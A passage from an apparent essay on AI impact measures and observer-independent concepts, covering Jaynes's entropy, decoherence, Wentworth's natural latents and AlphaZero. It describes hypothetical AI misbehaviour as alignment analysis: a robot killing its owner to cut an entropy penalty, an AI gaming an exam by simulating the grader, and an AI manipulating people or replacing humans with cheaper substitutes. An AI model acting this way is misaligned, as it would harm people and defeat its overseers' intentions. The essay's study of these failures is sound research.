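To illustrate this, Jaynes imagines two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element so rare that nobody has found it yet. Chemists today can't separate the two kinds. They assign zero entropy to mixing argon with argon, and this correctly predicts every measurement they can make.

In the next century, experimenters have Whifnium. They put pure A1 in one half of the box and pure A2 in the other, with a movable Whifnium piston between them. A2 passes through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides. A1 can't pass through, so it pushes the piston along until it fills the whole box. At 300 kelvin, one mole of A1 does about 1.7 kilojoules of work. With a second piston that lets only A1 through, the experimenters can get the same amount of work from A2. The total is the temperature multiplied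 by 11.5 J/K, or about 3.5 kilojoules, which is enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres.

If a later chemist simply removes the wall between the gases, every atom may happen to follow the same path it might have followed in an earlier chemist's experiment. The earlier chemist would assign this process an entropy change of zero and the later one 11.5 J/K, and Jaynes holds that neither is wrong. The two chemists group the same microstate differently because they can control different things.

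To someone who has never heard of Whifnium, the experiment with the pistons would seem to violate the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. The argon ends up with the temperature, pressure and energy it started with, yet heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work. A third person, who knows that A2 is itself a mixture of two kinds, could show the experimenters a similar apparent violation. Jaynes concludes that the second law holds only relative to a chosen set of variables, in the sense that nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating those variables.

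Jaynes had derived the second law from this idea much earlier, in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965). He argued that an experimenter who controls only a few large-scale quantities can't choose a microstate, so each repetition starts somewhere in a group of microstates of size *W*₀. The laws of motion carry this group to another region of phase space with exactly the same volume. If the experiment always ends in a particular macrostate, the whole region has to fit inside that macrostate's group of microstates. The final group therefore can't be smaller than *W*₀, and the entropy can't have fallen.

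Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic", and in 1965 he gave the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. One experimenter describes it by its temperature, pressure and volume, another by its temperature, strain and electric polarisation, and they find different entropies for the same crystal. It makes no sense to ask what the crystal's entropy is until someone has chosen the variables. Gibbs had made a similar point in the preface to his 1902 book on statistical mechanics, where he wrote that the laws of thermodynamics describe mechanical systems as they appear to "beings who have not the fineness of perception" to notice single particles.

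This is a clear case of selection by human senses and scale, but "anthropomorphic" slightly overstates it, because the experimenter in Jaynes's argument doesn't have to be human. A robot with the two pistons would get the same 3.5 kilojoules from the box as a chemist. Entropy depends on the experimenter's equipment, much as the state representation that Lamb and colleagues proposed depends on a robot's actuators. Entropy also contains almost no information about people, apart from what some of them can measure and control.

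Some physicists now write the choice of measurement into the definition. **Observational entropy** belongs to a state and a particular measurement together:

*S* = *k* Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*W*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of result *i* and *W*ᵢ is the number of microstates that would give this result. If one result is certain, this is Boltzmann's formula again. Take the room with a lamp, a door and a vase, and treat its eight possible states as if they were microstates. Suppose the lamp is on, the door is shut and the vase is whole. For an observer who checks only the lamp, four states are possible and the entropy is *k* ln 4. For one who checks the lamp and the door it is *k* ln 2, and for one who checks everything it is zero. The formula makes it impossible to overlook that somebody has chosen a measurement, but it gives no help in choosing one.

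### Variables that obey laws of their own

Jaynes let experimenters choose their variables, provided the variables have reproducible connections with one another, such as the law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Many variables lack such connections. If most of the air in a room starts in the left half, the share of molecules there falls towards 50% at a predictable rate. But whether the number of molecules there is odd or even changes every time one crosses the middle, so an agent could record it for years without learning to predict the next reading from the earlier ones.

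The philosopher Katie Robertson uses this sort of difference to defend coarse-graining. In *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (2018), she asks how irreversible processes can arise when the fundamental laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Physicists derive irreversible equations from these laws by coarse-graining, and a common justification is that people can't measure microstates precisely. Robertson thinks this justification would make irreversibility an illusion or a fact about humans. On her view, coarse-graining is justified because it reveals **autonomous** dynamics, meaning that the large-scale variables follow laws of their own.

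In the simplest case, let *T* take each microstate to the one that follows it a moment later. A coarse-graining *f* then has autonomous dynamics if there is a rule *F* such that

*f*(*T*(*s*)) = *F*(*f*(*s*))

for every microstate *s*. One can let the molecules move and then look at the group, or look at the group and apply *F*, and the answer is the same. Whether such a rule exists depends on the laws of motion, and no one's eyesight or purposes come into it.

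Robertson's criterion is a good reply to Jaynes, who complained in 1965 that attempts to prove the second law by coarse-graining got their result only from the "artificial coarse-graining operation". The criterion separates groupings that only discard information from groupings that reveal a law. Physicists seem to use it already. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) finds that a standard method for deriving large-scale equations uses the criterion, although it acknowledges that a coarse-graining can also introduce artefacts that one might call anthropocentric. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) gives the example of swimming bacteria, where researchers derive equations for a whole population from a theory of individual swimmers. Their aim is a usable theory of the population, not an explanation of the direction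 of time.

Autonomy may also help with a puzzle in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008). Boltzmann's method divides positions and momenta into small cells, but it gives wrong results if it divides energy the same way. Neither the limits of observation nor a gap between small and large scales explains why. A believer in autonomy can answer that the right grouping is whichever one yields laws. The *Field Guide* calls it safer to treat coarse-graining as a useful expedient that physics could ultimately do without.

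Too many groupings are autonomous for Robertson's criterion to single out a human-free *f*. The criterion closely resembles bisimulation's condition on the chances of moving between groups, which allowed five groupings of the room with the door and the painted wall, including one as artificial as "grue". Similarly, a single macrostate containing every possible microstate of a gas has perfectly autonomous dynamics, because the gas never leaves it. The complete list of positions and velocities is autonomous too. Robertson (2021) argues in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* that autonomy comes in degrees, so a designer considering groupings between these extremes would also have to decide how many exceptions a law may have.

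The criterion would rightly discard whether the number of air molecules is odd or even, but it would keep the position of a speck of dust that has settled for good, because the speck's position today perfectly predicts its position tomorrow.

### How the environment makes records

Quantum theory may offer another way to identify objects without relying on what anyone wants. A quantum system can be in a **superposition**, a combination of alternatives such as being on the left and being on the right. These alternatives can interfere, so that the probability of a later result differs from the sum of the probabilities for each alternative. Experimenters observe this interference with electrons and photons but not with vases, and **decoherence** explains why.

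Suppose an object is in a superposition of left and right, and its environment is initially in a state *E*. The environment includes the air and light around the object, and these bounce off differently depending on where it is. The combined state therefore changes as follows:

(*a*|left⟩ + *b*|right⟩)|*E*⟩ → *a*|left⟩|*E*_L⟩ + *b*|right⟩|*E*_R⟩

The interference detectable by examining the object alone is proportional to the overlap of *E*_L and *E*_R. The overlap is 1 if the two environment states are the same and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. If each molecule that bounces off the object multiplies the overlap by 0.99, a thousand molecules reduce it from 1 to 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. More than 10^26 air molecules strike an ordinary vase every second, so no detectable interference remains.

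States with a definite position remain stable under this bombardment, but superpositions of distant positions don't. The physicist Wojciech Zurek worked out how the interaction selects these stable states, called **pointer states**. His later theory, **quantum Darwinism**, explains how many observers come to agree about them. Every photon that bounces off a vase carries away some information about the vase's position, so the environment soon contains a huge number of copies of that information. A person and a camera can each intercept a few of these photons and locate the vase in the same place without disturbing it. pchvykov's *Quantum Darwinism, social constructs, and the scientific method* uses the example of Schrödinger's cat, which a famous thought experiment puts in a superposition of alive and dead. Once the box is open, photons spread information about the cat whether or not anyone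 is watching.

A single correlation is not enough to determine what the record is about. Evans, in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, recounts an argument by the physicist Časlav Brukner in which one particle "observes" the spin of another. Their joint state might be

(|↑⟩|↑⟩ + |↓⟩|↓⟩)/√2

which looks like a record of whether the spin is up or down. But the same state is also equal to (|→⟩|→⟩ + |←⟩|←⟩)/√2, which looks just as much like a record of whether the spin points right or left. A particle can't have definite knowledge of both. A further copy removes the ambiguity, because nobody can rewrite |↑⟩|↑⟩|↑⟩ + |↓⟩|↓⟩|↓⟩ in terms of right and left as a sum of just two such matching products.

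This is the best case in physics for objects that don't depend on an observer. The environment makes the records, so a designer could in principle define the real properties of a room as those that the air and light record many times over.

### Dividing the world in two

The argument has assumed that we already know which part of the world is the object and which part is the environment. pchvykov openly sets this choice aside. To see how much depends on it, treat the door and the wall as quantum systems in the state

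(|open, red⟩ + |closed, blue⟩)/√2

If the door is the object and the wall is its environment, the door has decohered, because the wall's colour is a record of whether it is open. But one can also describe the room using the door and a variable called "match", which is *yes* for open-and-red and closed-and-blue and *no* for the other two combinations. This is the same artificial grouping that bisimulation allowed. The state then becomes

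(|open⟩ + |closed⟩)/√2 · |yes⟩

"Match" is *yes* in both alternatives, so it contains no record of the door, and the door hasn't decohered if "match" is treated as the environment. The physical state is the same in both descriptions, and the state alone doesn't make the wall a better environment than "match".

Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh tried to derive the division between object and environment from the dynamics. They begin with only the space of possible quantum states and the **Hamiltonian**, the operator that determines how a state changes over time. They then look for a division in which the object behaves almost classically, meaning that its pointer states become entangled with the environment only slowly and don't quickly spread out by themselves. Most ways of dividing the space fail this test. If the search works, no observer has to draw the boundary. Carroll and Singh did have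 to choose nearly classical behaviour as the criterion, but this assumes much less than a list of everyday objects would.

Cristi Stoica argues that no search of this type can have a unique answer. Suppose a division *D* passes a test stated only in terms of the Hamiltonian *H*, and let *U* be a transformation that leaves *H* unchanged, so that *UHU*⁻¹ = *H*. Applying *U* to *D* gives a division that passes the test equally well and is usually different from *D*. Letting an hour go by is such a transformation. Relative to the new division, the present quantum state describes the room at another time, perhaps an hour ago, when the vase was whole.

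Arguably, the dynamics still determine what types of object there are, because all these divisions contain the same types. But an impact measure depends on whether the vase is broken now, and to find this out, the designer must also specify which division the robot and its sensors belong to.

Fay Dowker and Adrian Kent found a related problem in the 1990s in an approach to quantum theory based on histories, which are sequences of events at successive times. Physicists can assign ordinary probabilities to a set of alternative histories if the histories don't interfere with one another. Dowker and Kent showed that a vast number of sets meet this condition, and that many of them can't be combined into one description. Most look nothing like a world of vases. Some look like the familiar world up to the present but not afterwards, and the condition gives no reason to expect the familiar world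 to continue.

A commenter on pchvykov's essay, drawing on a criticism by Ruth Kastner, argues that if the division is arbitrary, it is odd that physicists need a particular one to explain a given experiment. If it isn't arbitrary, someone needs to explain why it is right. The commenter thinks that some experiments even require a different division halfway through.

### Whether the observer's body draws the line

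Evans thinks the missing division comes from the observer. On this agent-centred account, an agent's body and instruments determine which variables it can measure and influence, and these variables determine what it treats as an object and what it treats as environment. Decoherence then makes certain facts stable relative to that division. Evans stresses that agents don't choose the division freely, because they can't choose their own bodies and the world also limits which interactions are possible.

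Evans argues that observations made with scientific instruments still depend on the human body, because an instrument responds to one type of input and ignores everything else, and engineers design it to produce something a person can perceive. A radio telescope, for example, detects waves that no eye can see, but its output is a picture or a column of numbers.

Defenders of quantum Darwinism explain in evolutionary terms why humans perceive pointer states. An animal needs information that lasts long enough to be useful, so natural selection favours senses that detect stable states. Evans replies that this again assumes a division into system and environment. Evans thinks people agree about the world because they belong to a class of agents with similar bodies, senses and tools. Whether an artificial system would belong to the same class depends on how far it shares these features.

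Evans goes much further and concludes that quantum mechanics is a peculiarly human description of the world, while admitting that this is speculative. The argument supports this conclusion only weakly, because air molecules bounce off a vase according to its position regardless of what observes it. Any agent that learns about things through contact or light will therefore tend to find positions stable. This presumably includes ticks, dogs and most possible robots, so the relevant class of agents could be far larger than humanity.

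Evans anticipates the complaint that this account confuses what agents can know with what exists, and replies by drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who denied that one can cleanly separate the two. Readers who accept this view may be satisfied. Others will probably think that the body explains which facts an agent can discover but not which facts exist.

Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023), in *Stepping down from mere appearance*, describe a simple agent that makes the dependence easier to see. It has actuators, sensors and a learning machine, all powered by a difference in temperature. For each action, the machine predicts what the sensors will register and adjusts itself when it is wrong, because errors waste energy. It eventually learns a set of relations between actions and sensations, which serve as its laws of physics. Shrapnel and colleagues argue that such an agent can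 hardly avoid centring this model on itself and its own actions. But as with the tick, nothing about the model needs to be human.

### Quantum field theory as a benchmark

Quantum field theory describes particles such as electrons and photons as excitations of fields that extend through space. Its equations contain no information about people, and people's interests don't determine which quantities appear in them. Physicists usually coarse-grain by leaving out details below some chosen length, but they can often show that those details make little difference at larger scales. This is another example of Robertson's autonomy, so the choice of length doesn't make the theory especially human.

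The theory is surprisingly hard to interpret as an ontology, though. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *A Husserlian ontology of the science of physics*, quote the philosopher Peter Simons asking whether fields are fundamental and particles merely aspects of them, or the other way round. Simons thinks physics supports several answers at once. Landgrebe and Smith go further and deny that anyone can derive an ontology of matter from the theory.

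One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples is a 1967 experiment in which Pfleegor and Mandel shone two separate lasers at the same place, so weakly that usually only one photon was present at a time. An interference pattern still appeared, although interference needs a contribution from both lasers. Each detection registers a single photon, yet one can't say which laser it came from or what path it took. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the equation predicts measurements without describing an ordinary thing. They classify the photon, along with spin and the basic forces, as an "ideality", an abstract entity that physicists connect with measurements by convention.

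They also hold that systems are "always delimited by fiat", meaning that a person decides where a system begins and ends, and the physical world does not settle the choice. A physicist can treat the Sun as one body in a solar system held together by gravity, or as a system in its own right whose elements are the particles it emits.

Landgrebe and Smith are nevertheless realists about trees, bodies and mass, which they think people can know through perception. Their view reverses the critic's benchmark by treating everyday objects as real and the entities of quantum field theory as products of human mathematics and measurement.

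Their argument depends on counting an entity as real only if people can grasp it through perception or some other non-mathematical intuition. Photons and quarks fail this demanding test. It isn't clear why reality should be limited to what people can grasp, and someone looking for a human-free ontology has particular reason to reject the test. The narrower point about systems is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on the test and agrees with the difficulty about decoherence. A designer can't read a list of objects off the equations of quantum field theory. A robot needs something more to plan with, though the theory may still be useful as a benchmark for spotting human choices.

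### The entropy of a broken vase

Suppose a designer accepts all this but still builds an impact measure from entropy, using the variables engineers normally use. The measure penalizes the robot for the entropy its actions add compared with doing nothing.

A one-kilogram vase that falls from a shelf one metre high turns about 10 joules into heat, which at 300 kelvin adds 0.033 J/K of entropy. The disorder of the shards, which is what people notice, adds almost nothing. If the vase breaks into a hundred pieces, and each piece could lie in 10^30 distinguishable ways, the extra entropy is *k* ln(10^3000), or about 10^−19 J/K.

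Heating a litre of water from 20°C to boiling raises its entropy by about 1,000 J/K, as much as breaking 30,000 vases. Letting the neon and the argon mix is equivalent to breaking about 350. A robot that uses 100 watts adds roughly 20 J/K every minute, or 600 vases, just by running. The measure therefore roughly tracks energy use. Penalizing entropy increases would discourage an AI from boiling the sea, but in an ordinary house it would mostly discourage the robot from moving.

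It can also reward terrible acts. A living person gives off about 100 watts of heat, which adds as much entropy every second as ten broken vases. If the penalty is proportional to the entropy in the house and its surroundings, a robot could lower it by killing the owner. Penalising changes in either direction would remove this incentive, but the penalty for the death would be about the same as for switching off a 100-watt light bulb.

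A penalty based on decoherence does no better. If it counts how many records the environment acquires, switching on a lamp incurs a far larger penalty than breaking a vase, because even a small lamp emits about 10^19 photons a second and many of them carry away information about the room. If it counts how many recorded properties have changed, the broken vase matters, but so does every speck of dust and crumb that the robot's wheels have moved. The designer must then decide how much weight to give each change.

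Such measures would do well by Kumar and Garrabrant's standard, since they contain almost no information about people, but they miss most of what people want an impact measure to protect. Armstrong gives the example of a bucket of water beside a swimming pool. If both contain the same kind of water at the same temperature, pouring the bucket into the pool adds no entropy of mixing, even if the water in the bucket has great sentimental value. If the bucket contained water with a heavier isotope of hydrogen, the mixing would add entropy, but the owner might not mind.

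## Natural latents: a mathematical test for concepts that do not depend on the observer

A robot and a chemist working with the same box of gas both have reason to track its temperature, but not whether the number of molecules in one half is odd or even. John Wentworth thinks most of the things people have words for are like temperature in this respect. If he is right, a good coarse-graining depends little on the humans who use it, because any capable observer of the same world would arrive at much the same one.

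Wentworth explained this **natural abstraction hypothesis** in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He expects many kinds of mind to converge on roughly the same abstractions, mostly the ones humans already use, if some selection pressure shapes those minds in our physical world. He reasons that very little of what happens in a small region affects anything far away, so minds that deal with distant things have to keep track of the same few facts.

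Part of his evidence is how fast children learn words. A million-bit picture has 2^1,000,000 possible forms. A child who considered every possible way of sorting pictures into apples and non-apples would need about that many labelled examples to learn the word "apple", but babies need only one or two, so they must favour certain groupings before anyone names them. This is good evidence that people share a strong bias towards some concepts. But all babies have human brains and senses, so they would learn just as fast if the bias were peculiar to our species.

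The argument about distance resembles the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. The information each whisper carries about the original message can shrink but never grow, so it eventually levels off, and what remains passes from one person to the next almost perfectly. Wentworth's **telephone theorem** applies this to physics, where things directly affect only their neighbours. A gear's rotation speed affects things across the room, while the jiggling of one of its atoms is soon lost in noise. Critics objected that the theorem is about infinitely long lines. In another galaxy, the gear's rotation is lost in noise too, even though it is a good example of a useful concept. Wentworth agreed that this was a weakness, and his later theory doesn't need a notion of distance.

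### Two conditions on a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider an observer who explains observations using a **latent variable**, which is a quantity the observer infers and doesn't observe directly. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of what the observer sees. A latent variable Λ is a **natural latent** over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ). To someone who knows Λ, one part reveals nothing further about the other.
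- **Redundancy:** Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a coin's bias *p*, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. If the first batch contains 700 heads, the second will probably contain about 700 too, because both depend on the same bias. Someone who already knows the bias can't predict the second batch any better by seeing the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also comes close to satisfying redundancy, since the share of heads in either batch estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000), which is at most 0.016.

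The parity of the total number of heads in all 2,000 flips (whether it is odd or even) fails both conditions. It fails redundancy because somebody who has seen only the first batch can't tell what it is. The second batch is about as likely to contain an odd number of heads as an even one, unless the coin nearly always lands the same way up. Parity fails mediation because knowing that the total is even doesn't explain why both batches contained about 700 heads. A complete record of the first batch satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second. The two conditions therefore rule out parity and the complete record without anyone having to judge them uninteresting.

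Rounding the bias doesn't make it an exact natural latent. Suppose Λ is the bias to the nearest tenth. A batch with 550 heads leaves it unclear whether Λ is 0.5 or 0.6. Coins with biases of 0.46 and 0.54 both round to 0.5, but they produce about 460 and 540 heads. Someone who knows Λ can therefore still use one batch to improve a prediction of the other. Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy, so somebody has to decide how much of each error to accept, as with the approximate state abstractions of Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman.

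Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent exists only if some feature of one observation always equals some feature of the other, and the two are otherwise independent. If each batch is a single coin flip, the two flips are correlated, since they agree two thirds of the time, but they have no matching features except trivial ones such as "is a coin flip". A gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting the condition. Any moderately large region gives nearly the same temperature, and the molecules in well-separated regions are otherwise nearly independent, so temperature is approximately a natural latent.

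### What two observers must share

In the main theorem, two observers, Alice and Bob, have different models of the same world. They agree on what *X*₁ and *X*₂ are and on the probability of every combination of their values. Each observer has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but the two latents can otherwise differ in any way. If Alice's latent is natural, then the value of Bob's latent determines the value of hers.

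The proof is short in the exact case. Given the value of Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent by mediation. But Alice can calculate her latent from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can't always agree unless neither varies, so Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

The converse also holds. Bob might use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if she can recover it from *X*₁. The same applies to *X*₂, which he could use instead. So Alice can be sure that her latent translates into Bob's terms, whatever they are, only if it also satisfies redundancy. If both observers have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they have the same concept.

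Since real concepts meet the conditions only roughly, the approximate version matters most in practice. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent when Bob's is known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits, where ε_med is the error in Bob's mediation and ε_red the error in Alice's redundancy. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for an Alice who cares only about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Somebody who has seen only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. Bob thinks in terms of the exact bias, which has no mediation error. His concept therefore settles Alice's question to within about 0.12 bits. (Hers isn't a natural latent, because knowing that heads won doesn't reveal whether there were 510 heads or 990, but this direction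 of the theorem needs only redundancy from her.)

This is a strong result because the theorem places no conditions on Bob's senses, goals or hardware beyond what his predictions require. Even a very strange AI that met those requirements would have enough information to recover the concept. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that recovering it would be feasible in practice, because Bob's model might contain the concept only in a form like an encrypted file. On AXRP, Wentworth pointed out that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally. He suspects that selection for robust strategies makes this unlikely, but he has not proved it.

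It also does not follow that Alice will think in natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect that she will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for what the parts have in common, so it suits a system with limited memory. It is also the largest variable that one can work out from either part alone, so it suits a system that must keep working when one of its inputs fails. Both reasons are plausible, and they would apply to a tick or a robot as much as to a person.

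### Who chooses the parts

Alice and Bob agree in advance on the division into *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose that in the room with the door and the painted wall, either the door is open and the wall is red, or the door is closed and the wall is blue, with equal probability. If the door is *X*₁ and the wall is *X*₂, the variable that records which case holds is an exact natural latent. It accounts for the correlation between door and wall, and it can be determined from either one. But someone could describe the same room by the door and "match", an artificial variable that is *yes* in both cases and so reveals nothing about the door. The only natural latent is then a constant, which contains no information.

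Critics of the theory have made the same point with ordinary physics. If two particles stay close together, their positions share a great deal of information, but their centre of mass and the distance between them may share none. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth answers that there is a preferred way to divide the universe into parts, because things interact only with their neighbours. On his view, the parts should be separate patches of space and time rather than variables that mix distant patches. Any description works within a patch, since relabelling the states of *X*₁ doesn't affect either condition. The critics were not fully persuaded, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable that combines two places.

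Locality seems to me the right kind of answer, all the same.

Locality rules out "match", which combines a door with a wall on the other side of the room, on physical grounds rather than because of anyone's interests. But it doesn't settle how large the patches should be or where they should lie. For example, the coin's bias is approximately a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 flips but not over 2,000 single flips, since one flip reveals very little about it. Relatedly, Wentworth and Lorell recommend a few large parts because their error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

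The size of the parts also matters for an impact measure. On AXRP, Wentworth said that people care about large-scale changes and not about the rattling of air molecules, so a robust account of abstraction would also provide one of impact. Suppose *X*₁ is a complete description of the room now and *X*₂ a complete description of it tomorrow. The natural latent between two such moments is roughly whatever stays the same while everything else gets thoroughly mixed. This includes an intact vase but not the arrangement of the air, so a designer doesn't have to exclude the air explicitly. Unfortunately, it also includes a speck of dust that has settled for good. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two photographs instead, the dust drops out as long as the cameras can't resolve it, but then the distinctions depend on someone's choice of cameras.

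### Observers with different senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay from 2024, attributes agreement on concepts to similarities between the observers. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", even if it watches the same scene as a system with a colour camera. To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game on a six-by-six grid of randomly black or white pixels. Two systems with the same senses and memory limits can move a cursor and flip pixels. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making a black square in the middle with a white border. The first would presumably learn the concept "top half" and the second "middle square", and neither would need the other's concept. If the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it is close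 to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

A defender replied that only the surroundings have to be similar. Different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they found uses for both once they were capable enough. Different goals shouldn't prevent convergence either. The defender accepted that finding no convergence among capable, general-purpose systems with different goals would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. A capable, general-purpose system could avoid the natural abstractions only by making mistakes or by using enormous amounts of computation or data.

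The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Its pixels start at random, so no part of the grid contains information about any other part, and there is no natural latent to find. The concept "top half" comes only from the scoring rule. The game does show that an agent may need concepts that come entirely from its goal, and the theory gives no reason to expect another agent to have them.

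Another participant suggested putting both systems on the same board. The first would then have to learn "middle square" to predict what the second was about to do. Similarly, an AI that shares a planet with people has reason to learn where the border between two countries runs, even though the border may not follow any physical feature. This restores much of the convergence, but it does not help Kumar and Garrabrant, because an AI that learns human concepts to predict human behaviour is acquiring information about people.

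### How much evidence there is

Wentworth regards the hypothesis as an empirical claim, but the theory is much further along than the experiments. By early 2023 he had made only simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, using an earlier version of the theory. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten researchers work on the topic full time. Wentworth and Lorell cite similarities between neural networks as evidence of convergence, though many of those networks learned from data produced by people.

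Work on related theories gives some indirect support. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a method can recover the high-level factors behind a set of data, up to a simple change in how one expresses them. The researchers tried it on synthetic data and on a small network trained on a divisibility task. One recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept they were looking for. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on another measure of agreement, while negative-control concepts scored at most 0.14. The low scores are hard to interpret because the network may use a different strategy to solve the task. The proof also requires knowing the true number of factors in advance, which nobody does for an ordinary room.

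*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks why people, with no central coordinator, end up with concepts they can recognise in one another. It uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. One of its examples shows why we shouldn't expect convergence too soon. Greek astronomers for a time had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and only later recognised both as the planet Venus, though neither their eyes nor the sky had changed.

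### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers what would follow if the hypothesis were false. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects advanced AI to have concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters most. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right. In the extreme case, nobody could translate a human concept faithfully into the AI's terms. The AI could not follow instructions as people meant them, and people could not reliably interpret its thoughts. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own nearest concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted that concept but needed fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in that world.

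His example is an AI that uses the critic's benchmark as its actual model of the world, representing everything directly as quantum fields. The model includes people in full physical detail, so it contains all the information about their concepts, but the AI never uses those concepts to think. To give it the goal of improving a company, someone would have to specify the company in terms of fields.

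A participant objected that such a capable AI could surely work out human concepts when it needed them, much as physicists who know relativity still use Newton's mechanics for everyday problems. If asked whether a building belonged to the company, the AI could predict a person's answer. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, asked why the AI would bother with human concepts. To pass an exam, it could simulate the grader as a physical object and write whatever marks on paper led to a high score.

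The objector wondered why this mattered if the AI acted exactly as it would with human concepts. Another participant answered that the difference appears when no human is present. An AI trained to match the judgements of a wise philosopher might do so by predicting the sound waves where the philosopher stands. After the philosopher leaves, the sound waves there have nothing to do with wisdom, but the AI may still treat them as its guide. The objector replied that systems often behave differently outside their training, even when they have ordinary concepts. That is true, but a system that already has the concept of a philosopher has the simpler option of tracking the philosopher instead of a patch of air, and the field model doesn't.

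A further objection is that an AI unable to understand what people want could not understand their books either. It would have to rediscover science by slow experiment, and would be bad at manipulating anyone. This objection is persuasive for an AI with no access to human concepts, but it doesn't apply to the AI in Wentworth's illustration, which can predict a reader's behaviour without understanding the book.

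Human interests and senses played no part in selecting the field model's distinctions, so it is as free of humans as an ontology can be by the critic's standard, but it is nearly the worst possible by Kumar and Garrabrant's. It contains complete information about everyone, an AI could use it to find the most persuasive sentence by simulating the effect of every sound, and its simulated people are detailed enough to raise the problem of mind crime. A designer who wanted to avoid the hazards of human models would do much better with an ontology of the lamp, the door and the vase.

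### Having a concept and caring about it

Yudkowsky's comment on Wentworth's post is more moderate than the extreme case. He expects the greatest differences in "reflective" concepts, his term for those whose boundaries depend on the mind that has them. "Easy to understand" is an example. Easiness isn't in the environment, and an AI that never experiences effort may have no such category. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective, and another participant argued in support that people care about being happy or in pain and about having some control over their own futures. Looking for natural latents in an environment without people would not reveal these concerns.

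One might find them by looking at people. A third participant argued that any system that has to predict humans will probably represent their values explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict what they do. But the participant saw little reason for the AI's own values to resemble the ones it had represented. Agents with different goals can share a concept, as a doctor and a poisoner share the concept of a lethal dose.

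For the robot in the room, natural latents could supply a list of candidates for *f* to keep. On AXRP, Wentworth said this would narrow the search enormously, because anyone trying to learn human values would no longer have to consider every possible value function over quantum fields. A designer would then only have to choose from the list, but the two conditions don't determine which candidates to choose. If two photographs both show a vase, a crumb and which way a cushion faces, all three pass the test equally well, and a penalty that counted them equally would penalize turning the cushion as much as breaking the vase.

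The grandmother's vase is harder still, because photographs can't distinguish it from a copy. If *X*₁ is what the owner remembers and *X*₂ is what the owner's sister remembers, the identity of their grandmother's vase may well be a natural latent, because either memory reveals it and it explains why the memories agree. A robot could discover this latent without anyone listing it as important, but only by modelling two people's memories.

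## AlphaZero: concepts learned without human games

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero is a better test of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis than networks that learned from human data. It learned chess by playing against itself, so any human chess concepts inside it must have come from a source other than human games.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo learned partly from 30 million positions played by human experts before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any of this data. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, the Japanese form of chess.

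### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and outputs a list **p** of probabilities for the possible moves and a number *v* that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so at first neither output is useful.

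To choose a move, AlphaZero combines the network with a search that explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising. The search produces a second list of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than **p** because it takes later positions into account. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result *z*. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

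(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

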